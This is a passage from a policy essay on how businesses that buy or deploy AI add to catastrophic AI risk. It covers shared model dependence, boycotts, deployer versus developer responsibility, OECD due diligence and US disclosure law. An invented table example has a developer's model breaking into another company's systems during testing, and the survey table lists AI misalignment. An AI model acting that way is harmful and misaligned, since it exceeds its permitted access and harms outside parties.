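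| How the company adds to risk | What it can count | Do companies' figures add up? | Is there a usable factor for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays developers | Dollars paid to each developer | Yes | No, estimates differ thousands of times over |
| Adds to competitive pressure | Very little | No | No |
| Relies on a common model | Services that would stop, hours needed to switch | Only if someone knows which model each company uses | Partly, from past failures |
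| Runs agents that deal with others | Agents, blocked actions, incidents | No, the harm depends on the other agents | No |
| Hands decisions to AI | How often staff overrule the model | No | No |
| Gives AI wide access | Accounts and money an agent can reach | In part, but one flaw could expose many companies | Partly, for losses that money can measure |

Payments are the closest equivalent to emissions, and a company can find them in its invoices. Each customer's payment is so small compared with the industry's spending that doubling it probably about doubles the harm, unless the money happens to push a developer past a threshold. However, there is no factor for converting dollars into harm. A company can usefully report that it paid $8 million to one developer and $2 million to another, but if it multiplies those figures by an assumed chance of catastrophe, the result will mostly reflect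 that assumption.

For shared dependence, a number can mean a good deal without any estimate of catastrophe. Imagine ten banks of equal size. Six use model A, three use model B and one uses model C. If a supervisor picks two bank customers at random, the chance that both depend on the same model is 46%:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

If one bank moves from model A to model C, the chance falls to 38%. If the bank that uses model C moves to model A instead, it rises to 58%. A supervisor that knows which model each bank uses can therefore calculate how each bank's choice changes the risk to the system.

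The figure would be too optimistic if models A and C had the same weaknesses, as models from different developers often do. The supervisor could test this by giving both models the same tasks and counting how often they make the same mistakes. It could also ask each bank how many payments would stop if its model failed, and how long replacing the model would take. An auditor can check the answers by making the bank switch the model off for an afternoon.

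A company can estimate the risk from an AI system's access in a similar way. If the bank's assistant can move up to $5,000 per payment without a person's approval, and a person would notice a problem after 1,000 payments, a faulty assistant could lose about $5 million. The bank can halve that loss by halving the limit. If other banks use the same model with similar limits, a supervisor could add up the losses from a fault that affected all of them at once. The total would leave out harms other than lost money, such as an attacker reading customers' private messages.

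Competitive pressure and the handing over of decisions to AI are much harder to quantify. A bank may know how often its loan officers overrule the model, and a fall from 5% of cases to 1% would be a good reason to check whether they still read the files. But nobody knows what rate would be safe for one bank, let alone how low it could fall across the whole economy before people could no longer take back control of those decisions.

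## Does one customer's choice change anything?

A company that pays an AI developer $10 million a year accounts for about 0.006% of customer spending on frontier AI. Its managers may reasonably doubt that cancelling the contract would make anyone safer. Most purchases probably don't affect what developers build, but a few may have a large effect, so the average effect could still matter.

Doubt about whether one customer's choice matters applies mainly to the money a company pays and the pressure it puts on its rivals. If a bank stops its AI assistant from moving customers' money without approval, those customers are safer immediately, whatever other banks do.

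### The Sunday drive

Philosophers have debated the same doubt about climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, imagines going for a Sunday afternoon drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He argues that climate change will be just as bad if the driver stays at home, because the drive is like pouring a jug of water into a river already in flood. He considers a series of moral principles and concludes that none shows that individuals must cut their own emissions. Governments still have to act, so the driver should enjoy the drive and campaign for a law against it. By the same reasoning, a bank could keep its AI contract and lobby for stricter rules on developers.

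The argument that one person's choice changes nothing is weaker for emissions than it looks, because warming rises roughly in proportion to the carbon dioxide people emit. A single drive therefore does a tiny amount of harm, even if nobody could detect it. AI spending may work differently, because developers make some of their decisions in large steps, such as whether to build a data centre.

### A small chance of a large effect

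Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a butcher who orders another crate of 25 factory-farmed chickens each time the shop sells 25. Most customers have no effect on the order. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, each purchase causes farms to raise one more chicken.

The size of the step makes no difference to this average. If supply changes once per 1,000 purchases, each purchase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a change of 1,000:

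expected effect = 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1

Kagan adds that the actual effect depends on the final total, as in the earlier example with three or five adopters. If 1,400 people buy, any one of them could have stayed away without changing the order. But a buyer who doesn't know the total still has the same expected effect.

### Stock, waste and noise

Buyers often know something about how close sales are to the level at which a producer would make more. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) gives the example of a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. One purchase could in theory trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but the chance is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero.

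Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Shops keep spare stock and sell out-of-date meat for dog food, which absorbs small changes in demand. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly from the land and money they have, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects their decision. The table uses invented probabilities to show how such facts could change the result when supply moves in steps of 1,000.

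| What the buyer knows | Chance of triggering a change of 1,000 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how close the next step is | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Spare stock keeps sales far from the next step | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Nine in ten changes in orders get lost on the way to the producer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Sales are probably just below the next step | 1 in 10 | 100 |

In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), Isaacs, Lerner and Russell accept the T-shirt example but deny that the chicken market works that way. A shop that always orders 1,000 spare chickens wastes more than one that orders none, but an extra sale changes both shops' next orders by the same amount. If nine in ten changes in orders never reached the farms, a million extra purchases would lose nine-tenths of their effect. Yet economists estimate that farms raise about 760,000 more chickens when people buy a million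 more.

A shopper also can't know that national sales are far from every step at which farms would change production. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that someone can predict yearly US consumption to within about 20 million chickens either way. Under that assumption, buying one chicken causes farms to raise at least 0.68 more chickens on average. In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman explain how a signal as weak as one shopper's choice could matter. Most farms absorb a small fall in price, but a farm barely breaking even may close.

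Not everyone accepts these replies. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". But Isaacs and colleagues make the question easier to answer. If a large change in purchases affects supply, and buyers don't know which purchases will trigger a change, a single purchase should on average have a similar effect per dollar to the large change.

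Suppose an AI developer orders another $10 billion data centre each time its expected yearly revenue rises by $5 billion. A $10 million contract has a 1 in 500 chance of triggering an order, so on average it causes $20 million of spending. The customer can't rule out triggering an order just because the developer has spare capacity, since even the developer's own revenue forecasts could be wrong by billions. The calculation fails, however, if the developer would build the data centre whatever its customers paid.

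### Do developers need customers' money?

Some people who worry about AI keep their subscriptions because they think developers can raise all the capital they need. If OpenAI wanted another billion dollars, it could sell more shares. A $20 subscription might raise the share price very slightly, letting existing owners keep a little more of the company, but it would not change how much OpenAI spends.

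Others reply that investment in AI depends on proof that AI products sell. If hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT but nobody paid for it, investors would doubt that they could recover the cost of training.

In late 2025 the evidence seemed to favour the first view. Fortune (2025) reported on Deutsche Bank data showing that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions in five large European countries had not grown for four months. The day before, OpenAI had committed $500 billion to custom chips from Broadcom. Slow sales in one region clearly did not stop OpenAI from making that commitment, but it still had to find the money.

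By late 2026 that looked harder. *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target and faced a cash shortfall of about $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed OpenAI's, raised $81 billion from its share sale that month. This is what one would expect if investors reward sales, but two companies are too few to separate the effect of sales from everything else investors consider.

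Developers also differ in how much they depend on investors. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue covers less than half its spending. Anthropic's revenue covered about 96% of its expenses in the first nine months of the year, so it is hard to argue that its customers' money makes no difference.

The financing record best fits a view between the two. A developer that has just raised billions won't change this year's plans because one bank cancels. If customers overall spent much less for several years, investors would offer less money on worse terms, and developers would have to build less. One bank's cancellation would be a small part of such a drop in spending.

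A subscription can also cost the developer more than it brings in. 梁 reports that OpenAI's $200 plan could give a heavy user about $10,000 worth of use at the prices programmers pay. Serving that user probably costs OpenAI less than $10,000, but it could easily cost more than $200. If so, cancelling would save OpenAI money, but it would also leave the company with one fewer subscriber to show investors.

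### Who takes the customer's place?

When a bank gives up an AI contract, the developer can sell the same computing power to someone else, which is especially likely when computing power is scarce. In November 2026, according to 梁, OpenAI was reducing usage limits and blocking cheap shared accounts so that it could serve customers who paid more. Another customer would soon have used any computing power the bank gave up. The developer could also use the spare chips to train its next model, which might be worse than letting the bank keep using them.

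Over several years, other customers probably replace less of the lost spending. To attract them, the developer may have to lower its price a little, so it earns less from the same chips and has less reason to order more. If other customers replaced $6 million of the bank's $10 million, the bank's decision would still reduce the developer's revenue by $4 million. The estimate of 760,000 chickens per million already allows for other shoppers who buy more when the price falls, but nobody has a similar estimate for AI.

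Customers may also leave one developer only to pay another. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Mark Egan and three colleagues of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each company kept only 20% to 45% of its paying customers for a year, and switching rose around major model releases. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that consumers are much more loyal to AI than to any one provider.

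The study leaves out business accounts, which may be harder to move. But The Information reports that companies using the payment firm Ramp were cancelling more chatbot subscriptions while their overall spending on AI kept rising. A bank that replaces its chatbot with direct access to the same developer's models still supports that developer.

### Is it better to pay a careful developer?

A company that needs frontier AI can still choose whom to pay. Suppose again that a dollar paid to a careful developer does half as much harm as a dollar paid to a careless one. If the company moves its $10 million contract from the careless developer to the careful one, it halves the harm its money does, as long as neither developer changes its behaviour.

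But the careful developer could use the money to build stronger models sooner, and the careless one might hurry to win customers back. If the careless developer earns $50 billion in revenue, the lost contract is 0.02% of it. The switch achieves nothing if the developer responds by cutting corners and each remaining dollar of revenue then causes 0.01% more harm. More generally, the switch backfires if losing 1% of its revenue makes the careless developer more than about 0.5% more harmful per dollar.

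Nobody has measured how developers respond to losing a customer, and their response could increase the risk. A developer that knows it lost a contract because of its safety record has a reason to improve that record. If it doesn't know why the customer left, it may conclude that it needs a better model sooner, since customers often switch when a rival releases one. Switching is therefore more likely to do good if the company explains its reasons to both the developer it leaves and the one it joins.

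### Why informed companies would still do too little

In the earlier example of two AI suppliers, each of 10,000 companies could pay $20,000 a year to reduce the world's expected losses by $100,000, but this would reduce its own expected losses by only $10. Even if every company knew these figures exactly, each would do best to buy the cheaper product and hope that the others bought the safer one.

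This is called free riding, or benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. It differs from the problem Sinnott-Armstrong raised because each company's choice does make a worthwhile difference.

An agreement to switch together could help. If 3,000 companies switched, each would pay an extra $20,000, and its expected losses would fall by $30,000. Every member would gain as long as more than 2,000 companies switched. But a member that secretly went back to the cheaper product would save $20,000 and add only $10 to its own expected losses, so the group would need a way to check what its members buy. The 7,000 companies outside the agreement would get the same $30,000 benefit without paying anything.

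Large investors have a stronger incentive than any single company. A pension fund that owned shares in all 10,000 companies would want each of them to switch, because each switch would cost one company $20,000 and save the group $100,000. But much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people rather than companies. The fund would still gain if companies bore more than a fifth of the harm.

### What large buyers can ask for

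Unlike a single user, who can only pay or cancel, a large customer can negotiate. Roughly 250 customers each pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year. If 50 of them acted together, they would control at least $500 million in annual spending, or about 1% of Anthropic's expected 2026 revenue.

Suppose outside safety tests would cost a developer $50 million. The developer wouldn't pay for them to keep one $10 million contract, but it might to keep 50 such contracts. The 50 customers could write the tests into their contracts as a condition of adopting any new model. A developer without enough chips to serve every customer could still refuse and sell to someone else, so buyers have the least leverage when computing power is scarce.

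Banks could also send developers a shared questionnaire, much as CDP collects emissions data from suppliers on behalf of their customers. They could ask who outside the company tested a model, what the testers found and whether the developer delayed the release as a result. Each developer would answer only once, and the banks could compare its answers with its rivals'. Banks would need legal advice before agreeing to refuse a supplier together, because competition law restricts some joint boycotts.

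An insurer that covers a hundred banks using the same model could receive a hundred claims on the same day if the model failed, so it might charge less to banks that can switch quickly to a second supplier. But it has little reason to reward a bank for choosing a developer that makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely.

There is no clear public example of business customers persuading a frontier developer to test a model more thoroughly or delay its release. The nearest case is about privacy. In 2023, after criticism from developers who built products with its paid API, OpenAI stopped using API data to train its models by default. Those customers were protecting their own data, so the case doesn't show that businesses would press as hard for other people's safety.

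A powerful customer can also push for fewer restrictions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. That label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused. Within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive said the contract included "technical safeguards" against abuse.

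The Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms, but it quickly found another supplier. Customers who want more caution can switch suppliers only if at least one leading developer is willing to offer it.

### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026 and asked people to cancel ChatGPT. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leadership and to government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew quickly after the Pentagon deal. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, downloads fell by 13%, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store. The campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, but that count seems to include people who pledged something other than cancelling a paid subscription.

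The direct effect on OpenAI's revenue was probably small. Alberto considers what would happen if 10 million people left, including 500,000 paying subscribers. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target at the time.

The boycott's effect is also hard to separate from trends that had already begun. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market for AI apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the campaign took off. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) dates the surge in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025. The number of paying Claude customers then grew by about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), but that figure also includes people who came for reasons other than the boycott.

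Most existing subscribers stayed with ChatGPT. Of the Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still active subscribers six months later, according to the data company YipitData. Among people who had been paying for both, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5% kept only ChatGPT. Without the same figures for an earlier period, nobody can tell how many left because of the boycott.

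According to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026), the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. A boycott could do more damage at such a time if it made investors doubt future growth. *Pathways to AGI* takes the surge in demand for Claude as a sign that Anthropic's principles and commercial interests may be more compatible than critics thought. That would be encouraging for careful developers, but a developer's refusal of a military contract gives customers little evidence of how thoroughly it tests its models.

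### What abstaining costs

People who give up AI also lose its benefits. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used online experiments to measure how much money people would want in return for giving up generative AI. They estimate that its value to US consumers, beyond what consumers pay, is much larger than the industry's US revenue. A typical user who gives up AI may therefore lose more than the developer does, though the estimate includes users of free versions.

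Suppose a company pays the careless developer $10 million a year for AI that is worth $15 million to it. It would lose $5 million a year by stopping, or it could pay the careful developer $300,000 more for equally useful products. The table shows how much harm each dollar paid to the careless developer would have to cause for each choice to be worth its cost.

| Choice | Yearly cost to the company | Harm per dollar needed | Harm needed if other customers offset half the effect |
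|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the careful developer | $300,000 | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| Stop buying AI | $5 million | 50 cents | $1 |

Most of the earlier estimates of the harm were between 2 and 8 cents per dollar. Only the estimate based on a million deaths, at $2.50, was high enough to justify stopping altogether. At 8 cents, the company would do more good by keeping its AI and spending part of the $5 million on safety research.

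The company could also cut only its least useful AI spending. If $1 million of the $10 million pays for tools that are worth $1.05 million to the company, it would lose only $50,000 by cancelling them. Cancelling would be worthwhile if each dollar spent caused at least 5 cents of harm, or 10 cents if other customers offset half the effect.

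## Should responsibility fall on deployers or on developers?

A bank that worries about catastrophic AI risk can change suppliers, pay for safety research or use less AI, but it can't retrain a dangerous model or delay its release. The developer can do both, and a government can force it to. Critics therefore think that asking deployers to account for AI risk puts the burden on the wrong companies. They are largely right about dangers that come from the model itself, such as an ability to help design weapons, but less so about dangers that arise when many companies use models.

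### Why deployers might stick to their own uses

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, recommends that deployers handle the risks of their own uses of AI rather than systemic risks. A bank, for example, would start from a specific harm, such as wrongly refusing someone a mortgage, and work backwards to possible causes in the model, the data, staff training or the appeals process.

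One reason is that deployers lack the relevant expertise. A bank understands lending, but it employs few people who could judge whether a model would help someone make a virus. Companies in general are also poor judges of the harm they do to outsiders. The essay cites research on regulation which found that they lack independence and mainly represent people with an economic stake in them. Their routines can filter out the information about new risks that a regulator wants. A bank told to manage catastrophic AI risk might only add some questions to the form it sends suppliers.

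Another reason is that the bank controls only its own use of the model. It can't change how the developer tests the model or what other customers do with it, so a duty to manage those things would mostly produce paperwork.

The essay argues that many harms come from whole systems, so no company can find them by inspecting its own part. For example, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and nearly 1,400 people died because of a combination of the storm, broken levees, weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure. Attention to one of these causes, the levees, led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay recommends that policymakers map all the parts that produce a harm before they decide who should act.

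The essay criticises rules that concentrate on models. It argues that governments should rely less on both developers and deployers to police themselves, and that outside experts and affected groups should do more of the policing.

### A few developers and millions of customers

One argument for putting the duty on developers is that they can learn more about the models' risks for less money in total than their customers can. Suppose ten frontier developers each spend $50 million on thorough safety tests, for a total of $500 million. If 100,000 of their customers each spent $50,000 investigating the same models, they would spend $5 billion and learn less, because they could not see inside the models.

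Climate economists make a similar point about carbon taxes. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach calculated in 2009 that the United States could tax about 80% of its emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 companies, such as coal mines and oil refineries. Those companies would raise their prices, so a bank would pay for its emissions without calculating them. A tax or strict safety rule on AI developers could work the same way.

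A safeguard in a model also protects against many kinds of misuse at once, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

Governments could also make developers liable. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care, so it would have a reason to prevent that harm. But it can't pay more than it is worth. If a catastrophe cost $100 trillion and the developer was worth $1.5 trillion, its owners would bear at most 1.5% of the loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

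Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. In late 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Most developers gave no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and no clear point at which they would pause development. The scores cover only the written frameworks and don't measure how carefully each developer behaved.

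Outside checks have weaknesses too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the EU AI Act largely leaves the evaluation of general-purpose models to their developers. When the American and British government institutes jointly tested two models in 2024, they relied mainly on the industry's standard benchmarks.

Competition also gives developers a reason to cut safety work. Governments could correct this, but Saeri and colleagues warn that developers may lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups with the most power to reduce the risk could both fail to do so.

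These faults are better reasons for governments to give inspectors more power than to make 100,000 banks inspect their suppliers themselves. But until inspectors have that power, a bank can't assume that someone else has checked its supplier properly.

### The carbon footprint precedent

In the early 2000s the oil company BP ran advertisements that asked people about their "carbon footprint". In 2004 it put a calculator online for estimating the emissions from their daily lives. Ecologists had used a similar idea, the ecological footprint, since the 1990s, but BP's campaign helped make the phrase "carbon footprint" familiar. Critics accuse BP of shifting attention from the companies that sell fossil fuels to the people who burn them. Nobody knows how much the campaign affected climate policy.

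AI developers could similarly offer customers a tool to calculate their "AI risk footprint" while lobbying against limits on their own models. They can also shift responsibility by banning misuse in their contracts and then blaming customers who break the terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts this with the car industry, where manufacturers must plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if a contract forbids it.

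However, company carbon accounting, unlike BP's calculator, also covers the producer. Under Scope 3, an oil company reports the emissions from burning the fuel it sells, regardless of how much its customers report. The double counting that critics dislike stops the producer from passing its emissions on to someone else. Accounting for AI risk would need the same protection, so that nothing a deployer reported could reduce what the developer had to do. A government that asked only deployers to account for the risk would be repeating BP's approach.

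A large bank, unlike a commuter with an online calculator, can also negotiate with its supplier.

### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

The fullest evidence on what specialists think comes from the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, who recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Using the Delphi method, they asked the experts the same questions in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own ratings. They rated risks only in areas they knew, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

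For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The average for dangerous capabilities fell by almost half, to 12%, and for competitive dynamics by more than half, to 7%. The survey did not specify the precautions or who would take them, so it can't show how much of the improvement would depend on deployers.

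The experts also scored each group's responsibility for each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The score combined whether the group ought to lead, whether it had the skills and resources to act, and how far it caused the harm. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri et al.) reports the average scores for companies, and the table shows them for ten of the risks.

| Risk | Developers of general-purpose AI | Deployers |
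|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Multi-agent risks | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| False information | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Loss of human agency | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Environmental harm | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Power centralization | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Across the 23 risks with published scores, developers averaged 4.5 and deployers 4.1. Developers scored higher on 20 risks, tied with deployers on multi-agent risks and disinformation, and scored lower only on environmental harm. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had median scores of 4 or 5 on most risks, much like developers.

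The experts rated deployers' responsibility highest for multi-agent risks, which only one of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledges. Deployers' lowest score was 3.7, for power centralization, so the experts held them at least partly responsible for all of these risks. But the gap between developers' and deployers' scores was widest for misalignment and competitive dynamics, where a deployer can do little except choose its supplier carefully.

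A deployer and a developer can both score 4.7 on the same risk, because each can have a serious duty to act and these scores are not shares of the blame.

The experts may worry about AI more than most people in their fields, since some volunteered for the survey. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, itself a deployer, paid for this survey too. The responsibility scores also combine different judgements. One expert might give deployers a 4 because they cause harm, and another because they could prevent it. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them.

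They conclude that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility, with other groups adding layers of defence. They also warn of an "accountability sink", where so many groups share a duty that nobody carries it out.

### What only deployers can do

Some dangers arise only when a company puts a model to use. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that two AI systems can be harmless alone but dangerous when they interact. A developer can test its purchasing agent against copies of that agent, but not against every supplier's agent that a bank using it will encounter. The developer also does not decide how many loan files each of the bank's officers must check in a day.

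Rules for developers can also be too strict. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers were blamed more for knife crime than the people who committed it, they would eventually make only blunt knives. Some uses of a capable model are valuable in one setting and dangerous in another, and the company that chooses the setting can often judge this better than the developer.

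Deployers matter even more when they run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. The developer can't monitor or withdraw the model. If a bank runs one, the bank may be the only company that can restrict the model's access or shut it down.

Shared dependence on one model does not fit neatly into the essay's division between a company's own uses and systemic risk. A bank could find every use of its model safe while most of its rivals relied on the same one. The developer knows its customers, but often not which of their services would stop if the model failed. If the banks reported this to a supervisor, it could judge the combined risk, which fits the essay's call for a map of the whole system.

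Customers can also ask developers questions that a regulator may not. A regulator checks whether a developer has obeyed one country's law. A bank that operates in thirty countries can ask, before signing a contract, how the model behaves in the job the bank has planned for it, even where there is no AI law. Large buyers might get better answers by acting together.

Companies can share a duty without anyone dividing the responsibility into percentages. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example in its discussion of sexual images made or published without consent. Companies that build datasets can remove the images before anyone trains a model on them. Developers can block models from producing more, and payment companies can refuse to serve the sites that sell them. Organisations that work with victims can help identify the images. A payment company that does nothing can't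 defend itself by showing that the developer was more to blame.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The OECD guidance gives companies a test for this kind of shared responsibility. What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved in that harm.

- A company that causes a harm should stop it, or prevent it if it has not happened yet, and repair any damage.
- A company that contributes to a harm should end its own part, help repair the damage and use its influence to reduce the remaining risk. A company contributes if its actions cause the harm in combination with those of others, or if it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. The contribution must be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones.
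- A company is directly linked to a harm when a business partner causes it in connection with the company's own products, services or operations. It should press the partner to prevent or reduce the harm.

In one of the guidance's examples, a company developing an AI system to detect skin cancer buys images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling graphic pictures without support. The company has not caused or contributed to their suffering, but it is directly linked to it. If the company keeps buying and does nothing, the link may become a contribution over time.

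The table applies the test to three invented deployers.

| Deployer | What happens | Likely involvement | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank lets an AI system freeze accounts without human review | It locks thousands of innocent customers out of their money | Causes | Stop the automatic freezes and compensate customers |
| A payment company that handles a third of a country's card payments adopts the model its largest banks use, with no backup | The model fails, and shops across the country can't take cards | Contributes | Build a backup, help repair the damage and press the banks to do the same |
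| A retailer buys a writing assistant | While testing the assistant's model, the developer lets it break into another company's systems | Directly linked | Press the developer to contain its tests better |

None of the three has to estimate a share of the harm. The payment company does have to judge whether its part is substantial, and two honest companies could disagree about that. A corner shop using the same model would almost certainly not play a substantial part.

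The test is much less useful when applied to the money that customers pay, which a developer might use to build a more powerful model that later causes a catastrophe. In the skin cancer example, the workers were harmed while making the product that the company bought. The retailer's writing assistant and the later model are different products, so it is doubtful whether the retailer is even directly linked to the catastrophe. Most people would also call a customer's share of the industry's revenue minor, even if the customer pays $10 million a year. The test could therefore excuse every customer, as materiality can in reporting rules.

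The guidance still gives customers something to do about a developer that seems dangerous. When a company's checks flag an AI supplier as high-risk, it should ask:

- which standards the supplier follows
- which serious risks it has found, and how it ranked them
- what it is doing about them, and by when
- how it checks the results
- how it makes up for harm.

If the supplier won't answer, the customer can consult safety ratings, academic studies or reports by non-profits while still pressing for answers. The effort should match the company's size and influence and the severity of the harm, and a low-risk use may need only a first look. The guidance warns that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others", so a developer can't use its customers' checks as an excuse to do fewer of its own.

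### Investors who own both

Some investors own parts of almost every large company, including AI developers and the banks that buy from them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Such an investor can't escape an economy-wide loss by selling one company and buying another.

Suppose a listed developer could save $2 billion by cutting its safety tests short, but this would add a one in a thousand chance of a failure that costs other listed companies $10 trillion. Those companies' expected loss would be $10 billion. An investor who owns 1.5% of the developer and nothing else would gain $30 million. A fund that owns 1.5% of every listed company would gain the same $30 million but have an expected loss of $150 million on its other shares, so it has a financial interest in the developer finishing the tests.

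The fund has a reason to press deployers too. It could ask banks what safety evidence they require from suppliers and how long they could operate without their main model. The fund might also want one of its banks to pay more for a different model so that the banks it owns don't all fail together.

Investors have less power over developers than these sums suggest. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies. A broad fund profits when AI shares rise, so it may welcome a race between developers for years before any losses appear. It also considers only the harm that affects its investments.

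## Could a law require companies to report their contribution?

A US law that made companies estimate their own contribution to catastrophic AI risk would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. A law that required only facts, such as which AI models a company uses and what it lets them do, would be much more likely to be constitutional. Lawmakers in Europe have more freedom, but neither the EU nor any American state has made ordinary buyers of AI report on catastrophic risk.

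### California's climate laws in court

California passed two climate reporting laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives court estimates of how many companies must comply, roughly 1,971 with the first law and 2,675 with the second.

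The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, and other groups sued, arguing that the laws forced companies "to speak the State's preferred views on climate change", according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. On 9 November 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead, with the first reports due the next day. But they found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment.

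The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to compulsory disclosures:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to serve it. Few laws pass.
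- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the easiest to pass. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't burden the company unduly.

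The outcome therefore depends heavily on what counts as commercial speech. Advertisements clearly count, and the Ninth Circuit has also included information that helps people with "actual or potential" transactions (quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

### Why the judges split the scopes

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The court compared them to "product warnings in capital markets" because higher emissions may mean lower returns, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Companies also did not have to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy.

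These requirements then passed intermediate scrutiny. The court accepted that California had a substantial interest in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it credited studies that found cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. In Britain, cuts of that size faded after about two years, which weakens the evidence.

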